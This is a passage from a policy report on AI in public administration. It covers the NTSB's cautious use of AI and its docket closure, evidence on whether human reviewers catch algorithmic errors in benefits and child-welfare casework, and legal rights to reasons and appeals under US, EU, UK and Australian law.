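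The smaller model's restraint also led it to leave more than half of the solvable cases open. When it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time. Gemini was much better at describing what was missing. An investigator may find a precise request for evidence, such as the maintenance log, more useful than a correct refusal to draw a conclusion.

A model might also help by suggesting explanations to test. *Before the Action* (2026) describes a benchmark for this narrower task. An AI agent reads a complete safety report and writes hypotheses that a careful investigator could have formed from the factual part, without copying the official cause. The tested model sees only the factual part. A wrong suggestion does little harm if investigators can easily rule it out.

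### What the safety board allows

The board has moved from restricting AI to using it cautiously. In September 2024 the NTSB (2024) reported that it had no AI uses to list in the federal inventory. It had restricted generative AI for agency work because the technology would add "significant reliability and appropriateness risks" to complex, independent investigations.

A year later, the NTSB (2025) published a plan that allows more. Staff may use generative AI for administrative work with appropriate oversight, while investigative uses require special safeguards. The chief AI officer, other senior officials and a governance body must review every AI system before the board deploys it. The board must immediately suspend any system found to break the rules.

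The board's plan adds several criteria to the federal test for high-impact AI. Reviewers must consider whether a system could influence investigation conclusions, safety recommendations or appeals over pilots' and mariners' certificates, and whether it could affect public trust in the board's independence and objectivity. Even an accurate tool might damage that trust, for example if its supplier also sold software to the airline under investigation. The board does not expect to waive the minimum safeguards for any high-impact system.

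These controls are sensible, but the plan sets no accuracy threshold for an investigative tool. The studies above suggest that the board should test separately whether a tool finds the right cause and whether it detects when the evidence is insufficient.

By November 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was in the early stages of using AI, according to Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026). Warren Randolph, the acting head of its aviation safety office, gave the example of transcription with an aviation-focused language model. The board's scientists validate each transcript, which is necessary because speech recognisers can produce fluent text that nobody said. Randolph also said that the board uses closed models to keep sensitive information private, and that staff must declare any use of AI and remain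 responsible for the result.

Declaring AI use will help outsiders only if the declaration appears in the published report or the evidence files, and Randolph did not specify where staff have to make it. Federal law also prohibits the board from releasing cockpit audio, so outsiders cannot check a transcript against the recording and have to trust that the board's scientists caught any mistakes.

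### Why the board closed its public files

The board normally publishes a file of evidence, called a docket, for its investigations. In May 2026 it discovered that people had used AI to approximate cockpit audio from material in these files. Some of the material came from the continuing investigation of UPS flight 2976, which crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2025. The board temporarily took the whole docket system offline while it examined the extent of the problem and possible solutions, according to *NTSB*, an article by Godlewski in the aviation magazine FLYING.

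The board had good reasons to act. The law protects the privacy of crews whose last words may be on a recording, and hearing an imitation could be painful for their families. An imitation can also mislead, because a listener cannot tell which sounds reflect the original recording and which the software added. An invented pause or panicked tone could convince people that a pilot was to blame.

But closing the files also made the board's work harder to check. A final report presents the evidence investigators considered important, while the docket lets engineers, relatives, journalists and rival experts look for what they missed. This outside scrutiny matters more because courts generally do not review the board's findings on probable cause. If AI begins to influence those findings, outsiders will need the underlying evidence to tell whether a mistake came from the source material, the software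 or the investigator.

The board could instead withhold only the material that makes the imitations possible and keep the rest of each file public. Independent specialists would then be unable to use that material to check the board's analysis of sounds in the cockpit. The board could reduce this loss by letting qualified outsiders examine the material under supervision.

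## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Agencies usually answer doubts about their systems by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Department for Work and Pensions, Michigan's food-assistance office and the Medicare contractors all say this. The protection this gives people depends on how many of the system's errors that person corrects.

In the earlier example, a tool flags 6,700 of 100,000 claims, and 4,900 of those flags are wrong. If reviewers clear 80% of the wrong flags, 980 people are still wrongly accused, compared with 3,430 if they clear only 30%.

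| | No review | Reviewers clear 30% of wrong flags | Reviewers clear 80% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still wrongly accused | 4,900 | 3,430 | 980 |
| Wrong claims still flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Precision after review | 27% | 34% | 65% |

The table is based on the favorable assumption that reviewers never clear a correct flag. Even perfect reviewers would not catch the 200 wrong claims that the tool missed, because they never see them.

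### Why keep an official in charge?

Officials can deal with facts that nobody planned for. If a claimant misses a deadline because they were in hospital, a fixed-rule system records only that no reply arrived, but an official can hear the explanation, ask for a discharge letter and restart the claim. Claimants often don't know which fact matters until someone asks.

An official can also be held responsible. A manager can ask a caseworker to explain a refusal, and discipline one who ignored the evidence, but neither makes sense with software. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, counts the "essential human character" of agencies among the foundations of their place in the American constitutional system. On this view, an agency that hands its judgment to software loses some of its legitimacy,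 even if the software is accurate.

All these arguments assume that the official really considers the case. Karanicolas calls a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful.

### How reliable are officials on their own?

Officials are often slow and inconsistent. GAO estimated in 2017 that a typical disability claim's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which Social Security judge heard it. If one judge would approve 30 of 100 such claims and another would approve 76, they would decide at least 46 of them differently.

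*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites similar problems elsewhere. The estimated error rate in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system ranges from 20% to 40%. In 2017, injured veterans who appealed a benefit decision waited five to seven years on average, and an estimated 7% died while waiting. Some of the difficulty comes from the rules, which are so hard to learn that one unemployment adjudicator in California still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

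Magesh and colleagues also report that 44% of refusals of food assistance are incorrect. That figure probably overstates how many eligible people are refused, because the official measure also counts procedural mistakes, such as a faulty notice to a household that did not qualify.

These figures weaken the case for leaving everything to officials, but they don't show that software would do better. They also matter for the design of review, because if two judges disagree about half the time on the same file, they will also disagree about whether the software got it wrong.

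### Do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Psychologists first studied it in settings such as aircraft cockpits, where pilots overlooked problems that the automatic system had not signaled. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make a mistake stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are.

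The size of the bias depends on who does the reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result. When experts did something resembling their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate, but the pattern is plausible.

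*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a similar result. In its experiment, members of the public and participants from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, received wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The odds of following the advice were about 60% lower in the West Point group, although the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 19% to 81%. The task was military, so the result offers little evidence about benefit claims, except that the kind of reviewer can matter a great deal.

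The best-known evidence from real public casework is several years old and concerns a risk score used at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. Staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate if the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or more. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs because of a technical fault, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score.

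De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the call and could open the family's records themselves, which gave them good information for judging the case.

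The study's findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials simply obey the machine, although most of the miscalculated scores were close to the correct ones. The findings do not show that the officials' decisions about the children were right, since the corrected score is also only an estimate.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. This is sensible if extreme scores are more informative, but it also means that caseworkers will pay attention to a wrong score if the error is large enough to push a family to the top of the scale, while a small error may do no harm.

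Reviewers may also accept advice selectively. *'Just like I thought'*, a 2023 experiment with a mock predictive-policing system, found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers may reject bad recommendations, but they may also reject good ones that would have corrected a prejudice.

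Other Dutch experiments, published in 2023, tested directly for this kind of prejudice. Participants saw predictions of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. They showed no general automation bias, but they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, they did not find this bias against minority teachers. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, and if so, that alertness might fade.

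### Caseworkers with a language model

A language model gives its answer in confident prose rather than as a bare score. Gosciak and colleagues tested how this affects non-profit caseworkers answering questions about food assistance. The 31 caseworkers who worked unaided got 49% of the hard questions right. Another 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each of 45 questions. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

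The suggestions raised average accuracy by 21 percentage points. The gain was 8 points with the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, and 27 points with the best, which were right at least 96% of the time. But the caseworkers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The table covers the 35 questions on which some participants saw a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Correct answers after a wrong suggestion | Correct answers with no suggestion | Correct answers after a right suggestion |
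|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |

Three-quarters of caseworkers answered easy questions correctly on their own, but only 30% did when shown a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. On hard questions, those shown a wrong suggestion did worse than random guessing. Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65% of hard questions correctly.

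These figures also show how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. If *w*, *n* and *r* are the caseworkers' accuracy after a wrong suggestion, with none and after a right one, the break-even point is

(*n* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

That comes to about 17% for hard questions, 56% for medium ones and 81% for easy ones, though the last figure is rough because there were only four easy questions. A mediocre chatbot is therefore useful where staff know little but harmful where they know a lot.

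Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its true accuracy (correlation 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and this rate did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement depended mostly on personal habit.

The experiment probably understates how well a careful official could do, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up and 37% failed an attention check. The researchers kept the inattentive participants in the main results, reasoning that real caseworkers are distracted too.

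Magesh and colleagues built a different kind of tool, which uses a small language model to draft follow-up questions for claimants and employers, and tested it in Colorado's unemployment office. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, using the tool in some weeks but not in others. Quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing which ones the adjudicators had produced with the tool.

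All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it did not detectably improve quality, and the average saving of four seconds per claim could easily be due to chance. An agency that relied on a staff survey alone would have bought the tool. The two adjudicators who said it often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better questions with it and caught up with their colleagues. This suggests such tools could make decisions more consistent, though two people are very weak evidence.

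Results are better when the AI helps someone check a file. A default judgment is a court's ruling for the claimant when the other side never responds, so the judge sees only one party's documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check whether such a case meets each legal requirement. In 204 paired comparisons, it raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by over 25%. The gain is also given as 6.0%, apparently relative to accuracy without the assistant, which implies that accuracy rose from about 88% to 94% and errors fell by almost half. For one category of serious error, the rate of correct rejections rose by 33 percentage points.

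Benefit agencies face a similar problem when a claimant does not reply. An assistant that checked whether the file contained proof of each legal requirement for a debt might have stopped many of the Robodebt demands, if its list of requirements was correct.

Good results in a trial may also fade in daily work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a trial and a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles. It reports that accuracy improved by 40% on average, but that use of the chatbot tended to decline during the pilot.

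### Time, targets and missing documents

No experiment has measured what share of wrong flags a benefit agency's reviewers would clear. The closest real-world figure comes from the veterans' audit described earlier, in which staff reached the right result in about 43% of the claims with deficient summary sheets. Some of those deficiencies may not have affected the outcome, so staff may have caught the mistakes in fewer than 43% of the claims.

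Time per case is probably the easiest influence for an agency to change. Ford School (2025) quotes Ben Green, a professor at the school who studies government algorithms, on overseers who have many cases and a tight schedule. The Colorado trial offers some evidence that more time helps. Even when adjudicators in the trial worked without the tool, quality reviewers preferred their questions to the original ones in 56% of comparisons and preferred the originals in only 26%. These adjudicators had no backlog to clear, but they may also have been unusually skilled or taken more care because researchers were watching.

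Targets have a stronger effect when disagreeing with the system takes longer than agreeing. Suppose a reviewer has seven hours a day and a target of 40 flags, about 29 of which are wrong. Accepting a flag takes five minutes, but clearing one takes 25 because the reviewer must find the evidence and write a justification. To meet the target, the reviewer can clear only 11 of the wrong flags (38%) and must accept the other 18. Even someone who could spot every error immediately would do no better. With a target of 21 a day and the same error rate, the reviewer could clear every wrong flag.

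The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. An agency that requires a written reason only for disagreement discourages corrections in the same way, because disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. It could instead require a short reason for either choice.

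A formal penalty, such as a poor performance rating for frequent overrides, would probably do more damage, but the studies above did not test one. The closest example is Allegheny County's rule that staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. Staff there still overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, but we can't tell how many more they would have overridden without the rule.

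Even a careful reviewer cannot catch a mistake from the file alone if the document that would reveal it is missing. If a quarter of the 4,900 wrong flags can be disproved only with a payslip that is not in the file, 1,225 people will remain accused unless the reviewer contacts them or their employer. Software that selects what the reviewer reads can cause the same problem. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which case notes bore on a family's goals, especially in complex cases. A reviewer who read only the selected notes would have no way of knowing that relevant ones were missing.

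Review also takes staff time that agencies often expect AI to save. Shorey's study for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, cites a survey in which more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. Checking the 6,700 flags at half an hour each would take 3,350 hours, or roughly a year's work for two full-time employees. That is modest for 100,000 claims, but an agency that has already cut those jobs won't have the staff to do it.

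### Can a duty to review make things worse?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect. The second is that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the reviewer. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who accepted the result, although neither gave that person a realistic chance to catch the error.

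Robodebt fits this account, since its unlawful debts continued for more than two years after the government added a manual step.

The strongest reply to Green is that the evidence on reviewers is less bleak than his argument requires. The Allegheny staff noticed wrong scores, and experts doing familiar work show little automation bias. In Michigan, about half of the fraud findings that involved staff held up, a far higher share than of those the computer made alone. Half is still a terrible record, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no reason to think that claimants would have been better off without the staff.

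The claim about legitimacy is also hard to test, because we rarely know whether an agency would have dropped a system if it could not promise human review. Michigan and Australia both removed most staff checks before launching their systems, so agencies evidently don't need that promise to adopt a bad system.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works, rather than leave decisions to software. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. The replies above do little to weaken this proposal, because if reviewers are sometimes good and sometimes poor at catching errors, an agency should find out how well its own reviewers catch them.

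It could do so cheaply by slipping files with known false flags into the reviewers' ordinary work. If they cleared 80 of 100 such files, the true share of false flags they clear would probably be between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to distinguish good review from the 30% case.

### Which designs have evidence behind them?

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers decide before they see the system's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before relying on an AI's advice. Together, the three methods reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. The 199 participants were online volunteers or workers who chose healthier ingredients for meals, so the result may not apply to officials. Participants also disliked the designs that worked best.

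Deciding before seeing the machine's answer takes longer, and reviewers might then defend a mistaken first opinion, as the Dutch police experiment suggests. This approach seems most useful where the official can form a view from the file alone. The Department for Work and Pensions goes further and never shows caseworkers the score for an advance, but it has not published a test of whether this makes their decisions more accurate.

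The default-judgment study supports giving reviewers help tied to specific legal requirements. Older research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that automation bias falls when people expect to have to justify their decisions to others. The evidence for explaining the system's output is weaker, because explanations did not change the police officers' trust.

Of these methods, only auditing cases that the system did not flag can find the errors it missed. State and federal teams already do a version of this for unemployment insurance, checking a random sample of decisions every quarter. Random checks can be expensive when errors are rare. In the running example, 200 of the 93,300 unflagged claims are wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 would find about two. An agency would need to check more than 9,000 to find 20. It could reduce the cost by checking more of the claims that scored just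 below the cut-off, but it would still need to check some claims at random to estimate the total number of missed errors.

The case for automating only awards rests more on logic than on experiments. Software grants the clear cases, and an official decides all the others. Suppose an agency has 50,000 staff hours for 100,000 applications, or 30 minutes each. If software correctly grants 60,000 of them, staff have 75 minutes for each of the remaining 40,000. The design is attractive because most of the software's errors would cost public money instead of leaving someone without income.

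Automation has already produced errors in the Department of Veterans Affairs' payments to survivors. In the Medicare pilot, software may approve but not refuse. That rule does not by itself prevent hasty refusals, because a contractor's clinicians can still make them. Managers may also treat the staff hours freed by software as savings. Officials may come to suspect every application that the software did not grant, so the agency should tell them plainly that most of these are only incomplete or complicated.

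### Recalls and accidents

In recall monitoring, reviewers should spend much of their time checking the reports the software discarded. A manufacturer has lawyers and engineers who will object if the software wrongly flags its heater, but probably nobody will object if the software discards a report that a heater caught fire.

If the software wrongly discards 20 reports of the same defect and staff reread a random 5% of all discarded reports, they have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. A single report will rarely look like a pattern, so the reviewer must also search for similar ones, including under other product names. None of the experiments above tested this kind of review, and a benefits official's success at clearing individual flags is a poor predictor of how well it would work.

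Accident investigators have better conditions for review than most benefits staff. They have months instead of minutes, several colleagues check each draft, and technical experts from the firms involved have good reason to challenge findings against their firms. But a plausible explanation of a crash can be harder to check, because it may fit all the surviving evidence and still be wrong, whereas one payslip can often settle a flagged benefit claim.

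The main danger is that investigators read the model's explanation early and then look mostly for evidence that supports it. They could guard against this by writing down their own explanations, and what evidence would rule each one out, before they read the model's. They would also need to check the model's factual statements against the original recordings and logs.

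## What reasons and appeals does the law guarantee?

When an agency's reviewers miss a mistake, the claimant is often the only other person who could notice it. To get it corrected, the claimant needs to know the reasons for the decision and have someone independent hear the complaint. US law guarantees both to most people whose benefits an agency cuts, whether an official or software did the calculation. European law adds some rights that apply only to automated decisions. A manufacturer can contest a compulsory recall for years, but someone who disagrees with an accident investigation's official finding of probable cause has almost no way to challenge it.

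### The right to a hearing in the United States

Under due process, the Constitution requires the state to give people notice and a fair chance to be heard before taking away something they are entitled to. The US Supreme Court applied this requirement to welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City already sent people its reasons seven days before it stopped their payments, and they could reply in writing. But they could not appear in person or question witnesses until a hearing held after the payments had ended. State rules required that hearing within 10 working days of a request, but officials conceded that they did not meet the time limits.

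The Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before cutting a recipient's welfare. People who qualify for welfare have nothing else to live on, so a wrongful cut harms them while they wait for a hearing, and having to look for food and rent money makes it harder to fight the welfare office. The city had to give detailed reasons for the cut and let recipients bring a lawyer, present their case orally and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official then had to decide the case and state the reasons and evidence for the decision.

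Six years later the Court was less generous. The US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* concerned a man who lost his Social Security disability payments after officials reviewed his medical condition. The justices held that he had no right to a hearing before the payments stopped. Courts have since decided how much process a person is due by weighing three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose;
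- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administrative work.

The majority reasoned that disability insurance, unlike welfare, does not depend on poverty, and that medical reports are more objective than testimony about someone's private life. Eldridge could see the file, answer in writing and collect back pay if he won later. Justice Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession. Congress has since let most people whose disability benefits end on medical grounds keep receiving them until a judge rules. They must ask for this within about ten days, and may have to repay the money if they lose.

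### Weighing an automated cut

A tool's precision directly affects the second factor. The tool in the earlier example correctly flags 1,800 wrong claims and wrongly flags 4,900 correct ones. Suppose the agency stops a $500 monthly benefit for everyone flagged and takes six months to correct mistakes. It could instead hold hearings within two months, at $600 each, and keep paying until then. The table compares the costs for that tool and for a better one that wrongly flags only 200 correct claims, assuming everyone wrongly flagged asks for a hearing.

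| | 4,900 false positives | 200 false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Money withheld from entitled people if the agency cuts first | $14.7 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of their hearings if the agency waits | $2.9 million | $0.1 million |
| Two more months of payments on the 1,800 wrong claims | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |

The case for holding a hearing before cutting benefits is overwhelming with the poor tool, but with the better one, waiting costs the government more than cutting them immediately would take from entitled people. Judges consider more than the dollar totals, though, and losing $500 matters far more to a family without savings than to a state. The Court in *Mathews* also judged procedures by their risk of error in ordinary cases, so an agency that has never measured its tool's errors will find it hard to argue that the risk is low.

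Some safeguards cost so little that they should pass the test in nearly every case. For example, printing the income figure the software used adds almost nothing to the cost of a letter the agency has to send anyway.

The protection is strongest for people who already receive a benefit. Many lower courts extend it to applicants, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether they have the same right. The protection also does not let people demand individual hearings about a change in the law itself. In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), Congress had slightly reduced food assistance for households with earnings, and the Court accepted a vague notice that did not state each household's new amount. An agency might therefore defend a new formula as a change of policy for everyone, but that defence is weaker if the formula depends on an assessment of each person, as it did in Idaho.

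### A budget without a reason

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for home-based support for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. Software sets each person's annual budget using a statistical model that predicts need from an assessor's answers. The model starts from a constant and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. In July 2011 the state lowered the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, added a variable for living situation and stopped counting whether someone needed help with mobility. For one participant, the revised model subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments.

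Many budgets fell that autumn. The letters named the sources of information and said only that "your individual budget is calculated to be" a certain sum. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, the state also refused at first to disclose the formula, calling it a "trade secret".

The participants sued in 2012. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an order that blocked the cuts. Idaho argued that nobody could expect a budget to last, because the state recalculated it every year. The court replied that a state cannot shrink an entitlement by pointing to its own procedure for reducing it. Idaho also argued that a budget was only a calculation, which took nothing away until the state refused a service. The court replied that in practice the budget capped the services a person could get. Idaho's third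 argument was that an appeal might restore the money, but the court said people needed the reasons for a cut in order to appeal it. An agency must explain itself "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense".

That ruling decided only that the participants were likely to win. The trial judge went further in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016). The state's drafts of a replacement letter show how hard it can be to write a usable reason. The judge rejected the first draft, which came with a copy of the whole calculation and the assessor's inventory of needs, because participants still could not tell why their budgets had changed. A later draft had a box for the assessor to tick if they had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. If the assessor ticked it because someone else had said a man could now dress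 himself, the man would not learn who had said so and could not dispute it. The judge suggested a separate box for verified changes, with a line for the assessor to explain how they had verified the change.

The judge also found that the tool was unreliable. Idaho had started with 3,512 participant records but built the model on only 733 of them, about 21%. Many of the others had missing data, unmatched identity numbers or absurd values, including a budget of $24 million. The state's own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented in the remaining sample. Idaho argued that the sample was statistically significant, but a large sample can still be skewed. The judge added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too.

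Idaho estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or 360 to 540 people, but it had never checked the actual number. The judge held that such an unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He said he was "not requiring perfection", but told the two sides to agree on improvements and regular testing.

### An appeal that people can use

Idaho had an appeal process, but participants could get a higher budget only if they needed it for "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined. When the state rejected an informal appeal, it did not explain why. At hearings, it refused to let participants use the booklet in which the assessor had recorded their scores, because the publisher held the copyright. The assessor had to copy and add up scores from many pages by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of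 dollars. Participants could not prove a mistake in the booklet without using it. The judge weighed the *Mathews* factors and ruled that participants must be able to use the relevant pages, and suggested a protective order to limit copying.

Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. When asked how the department ensured that people with no one to help them could appeal, a state manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The judge ordered the state to get a commitment from a competent helper before confirming any cut. This order goes well beyond what most claimants can expect, and it was based on the participants' disabilities.

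In a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho promised a new tool. It chose an assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the user's manual, although the publisher sold the manual on its website. The state asked to withhold the manual, but in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023) a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Idaho refused, because without it the assessment "remains a black box" to participants. The publisher had already given notice that it would end the contract, and it would not change its position. By March 2025 Idaho still had no replacement, and the same court held the department in contempt in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025).

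A right to reasons is therefore worth a lot of money, but enforcing it can take a very long time. The ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016) says the court order restored about $30 million a year. That averages over $8,000 per participant, although the state had not cut everyone's budget. Participants can keep their old budgets, if those are higher, while they wait for the new tool. Idaho could have avoided part of the delay by securing the right to disclose the manual before it chose the assessment.

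### What must an agency show a court about its model?

Due process protects the chance to respond, and US administrative law also requires the decision itself to make sense. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside federal agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 car safety case, the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. Courts also judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it, a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). An agency that refuses a claim because of a score therefore cannot defend the refusal with a justification its lawyers worked out after the claimant sued.

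Judges have reviewed agencies' models of pollution, prices and accidents for decades. They usually defer to the agency on technical choices but expect it to disclose its method and explain its assumptions, and the model must be rationally related to what it represents. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that raised truck drivers' daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11. The agency had not revealed in time how it modelled crash risk, so critics had no proper chance to comment on the method.

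When an agency refuses a claim, these principles suggest that it should be able to show which version of the model it used and what data went in. It should also know how often the model is wrong on similar claims and why the official accepted the result. No statute sets out this list, which is an inference from general rules. An agency that cannot reproduce the output would struggle to show even which version it used.

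However, the government can sometimes win even when the data behind its evidence stays secret. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a disability applicant asked a job-market expert for the private survey data behind her testimony, and she declined to provide it. The Supreme Court held that a judge could still rely on her evidence. The case would be weak support for an agency seeking the same treatment for a vendor's confidential model, because a lawyer cannot cross-examine a score in the way the applicant's lawyer could question the expert at the hearing about her experience and methods.

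The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, but states have similar laws. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the state from applying an algorithm to several disabled people whose home-care hours it had reduced. The court did so because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new method. A claimant can sometimes win on procedural grounds like these without proving that the algorithm is inaccurate.

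### When is a score a decision in EU law?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. For benefits, the usual basis is a national law, which must include suitable safeguards. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the regulation itself guarantees the person the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

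An agency can try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result, but the Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in December 2023. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it.

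The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a vendor or another department calculates, if the officials who receive it nearly always follow it. The court gave no percentage for how often they must follow it, so agencies would need to know how often their staff depart from a score. It is also unclear whether selection for investigation counts as a significant effect. A request for one more document probably does not, but a home visit or a suspended payment might.

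People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The court considered what that means in February 2025, in a case brought by an Austrian woman. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which checks the claim and weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

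### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even when an official makes the decision using the system's output. Under *Article 86* of the Act, someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers listed high-risk systems, including those public authorities use to assess, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. It does not include a right of appeal, which has to come from national law.

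It is unclear when the right under Article 86 starts. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's amended *Article 113* does not delay Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules that classify benefit systems as high-risk from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A claimant could argue that a system on the Act's high-risk list is already covered, and the agency could reply that no such system is legally high-risk yet. Until a court settles the point, claimants can count on the right only from December 2027. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so some agencies may claim more time.

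### The UK loosens its rule, and Australia starts to reform

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, so approval by an official who reads none of the cases should not change its status. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still face tighter limits, which affects disability benefits because agencies can hardly assess them without medical evidence.

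British claimants can also ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider most benefit decisions, whether or not AI is involved, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. But they cannot appeal to the tribunal against being chosen for a review or being refused a Universal Credit advance. These are the two decisions for which the department uses or has tested the models described earlier.

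Australia has changed its institutions faster than its general law on automated decisions. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal whose unpublished rulings against Robodebt had been easy to ignore. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant point of law or have significant implications for government policy. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions with significant effects. Claimants will be able to learn from these policies that a system exists, but not the reasons for a particular debt.

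The Royal Commission had asked for more, including a consistent legal framework for automation. The government accepted the idea and consulted on it from November 2024 to January 2025. If the privacy rule had existed in 2016, a Robodebt recipient could have read that the department used income data automatically without learning that it had divided a year's pay by 26.

### Three explanations of one refusal

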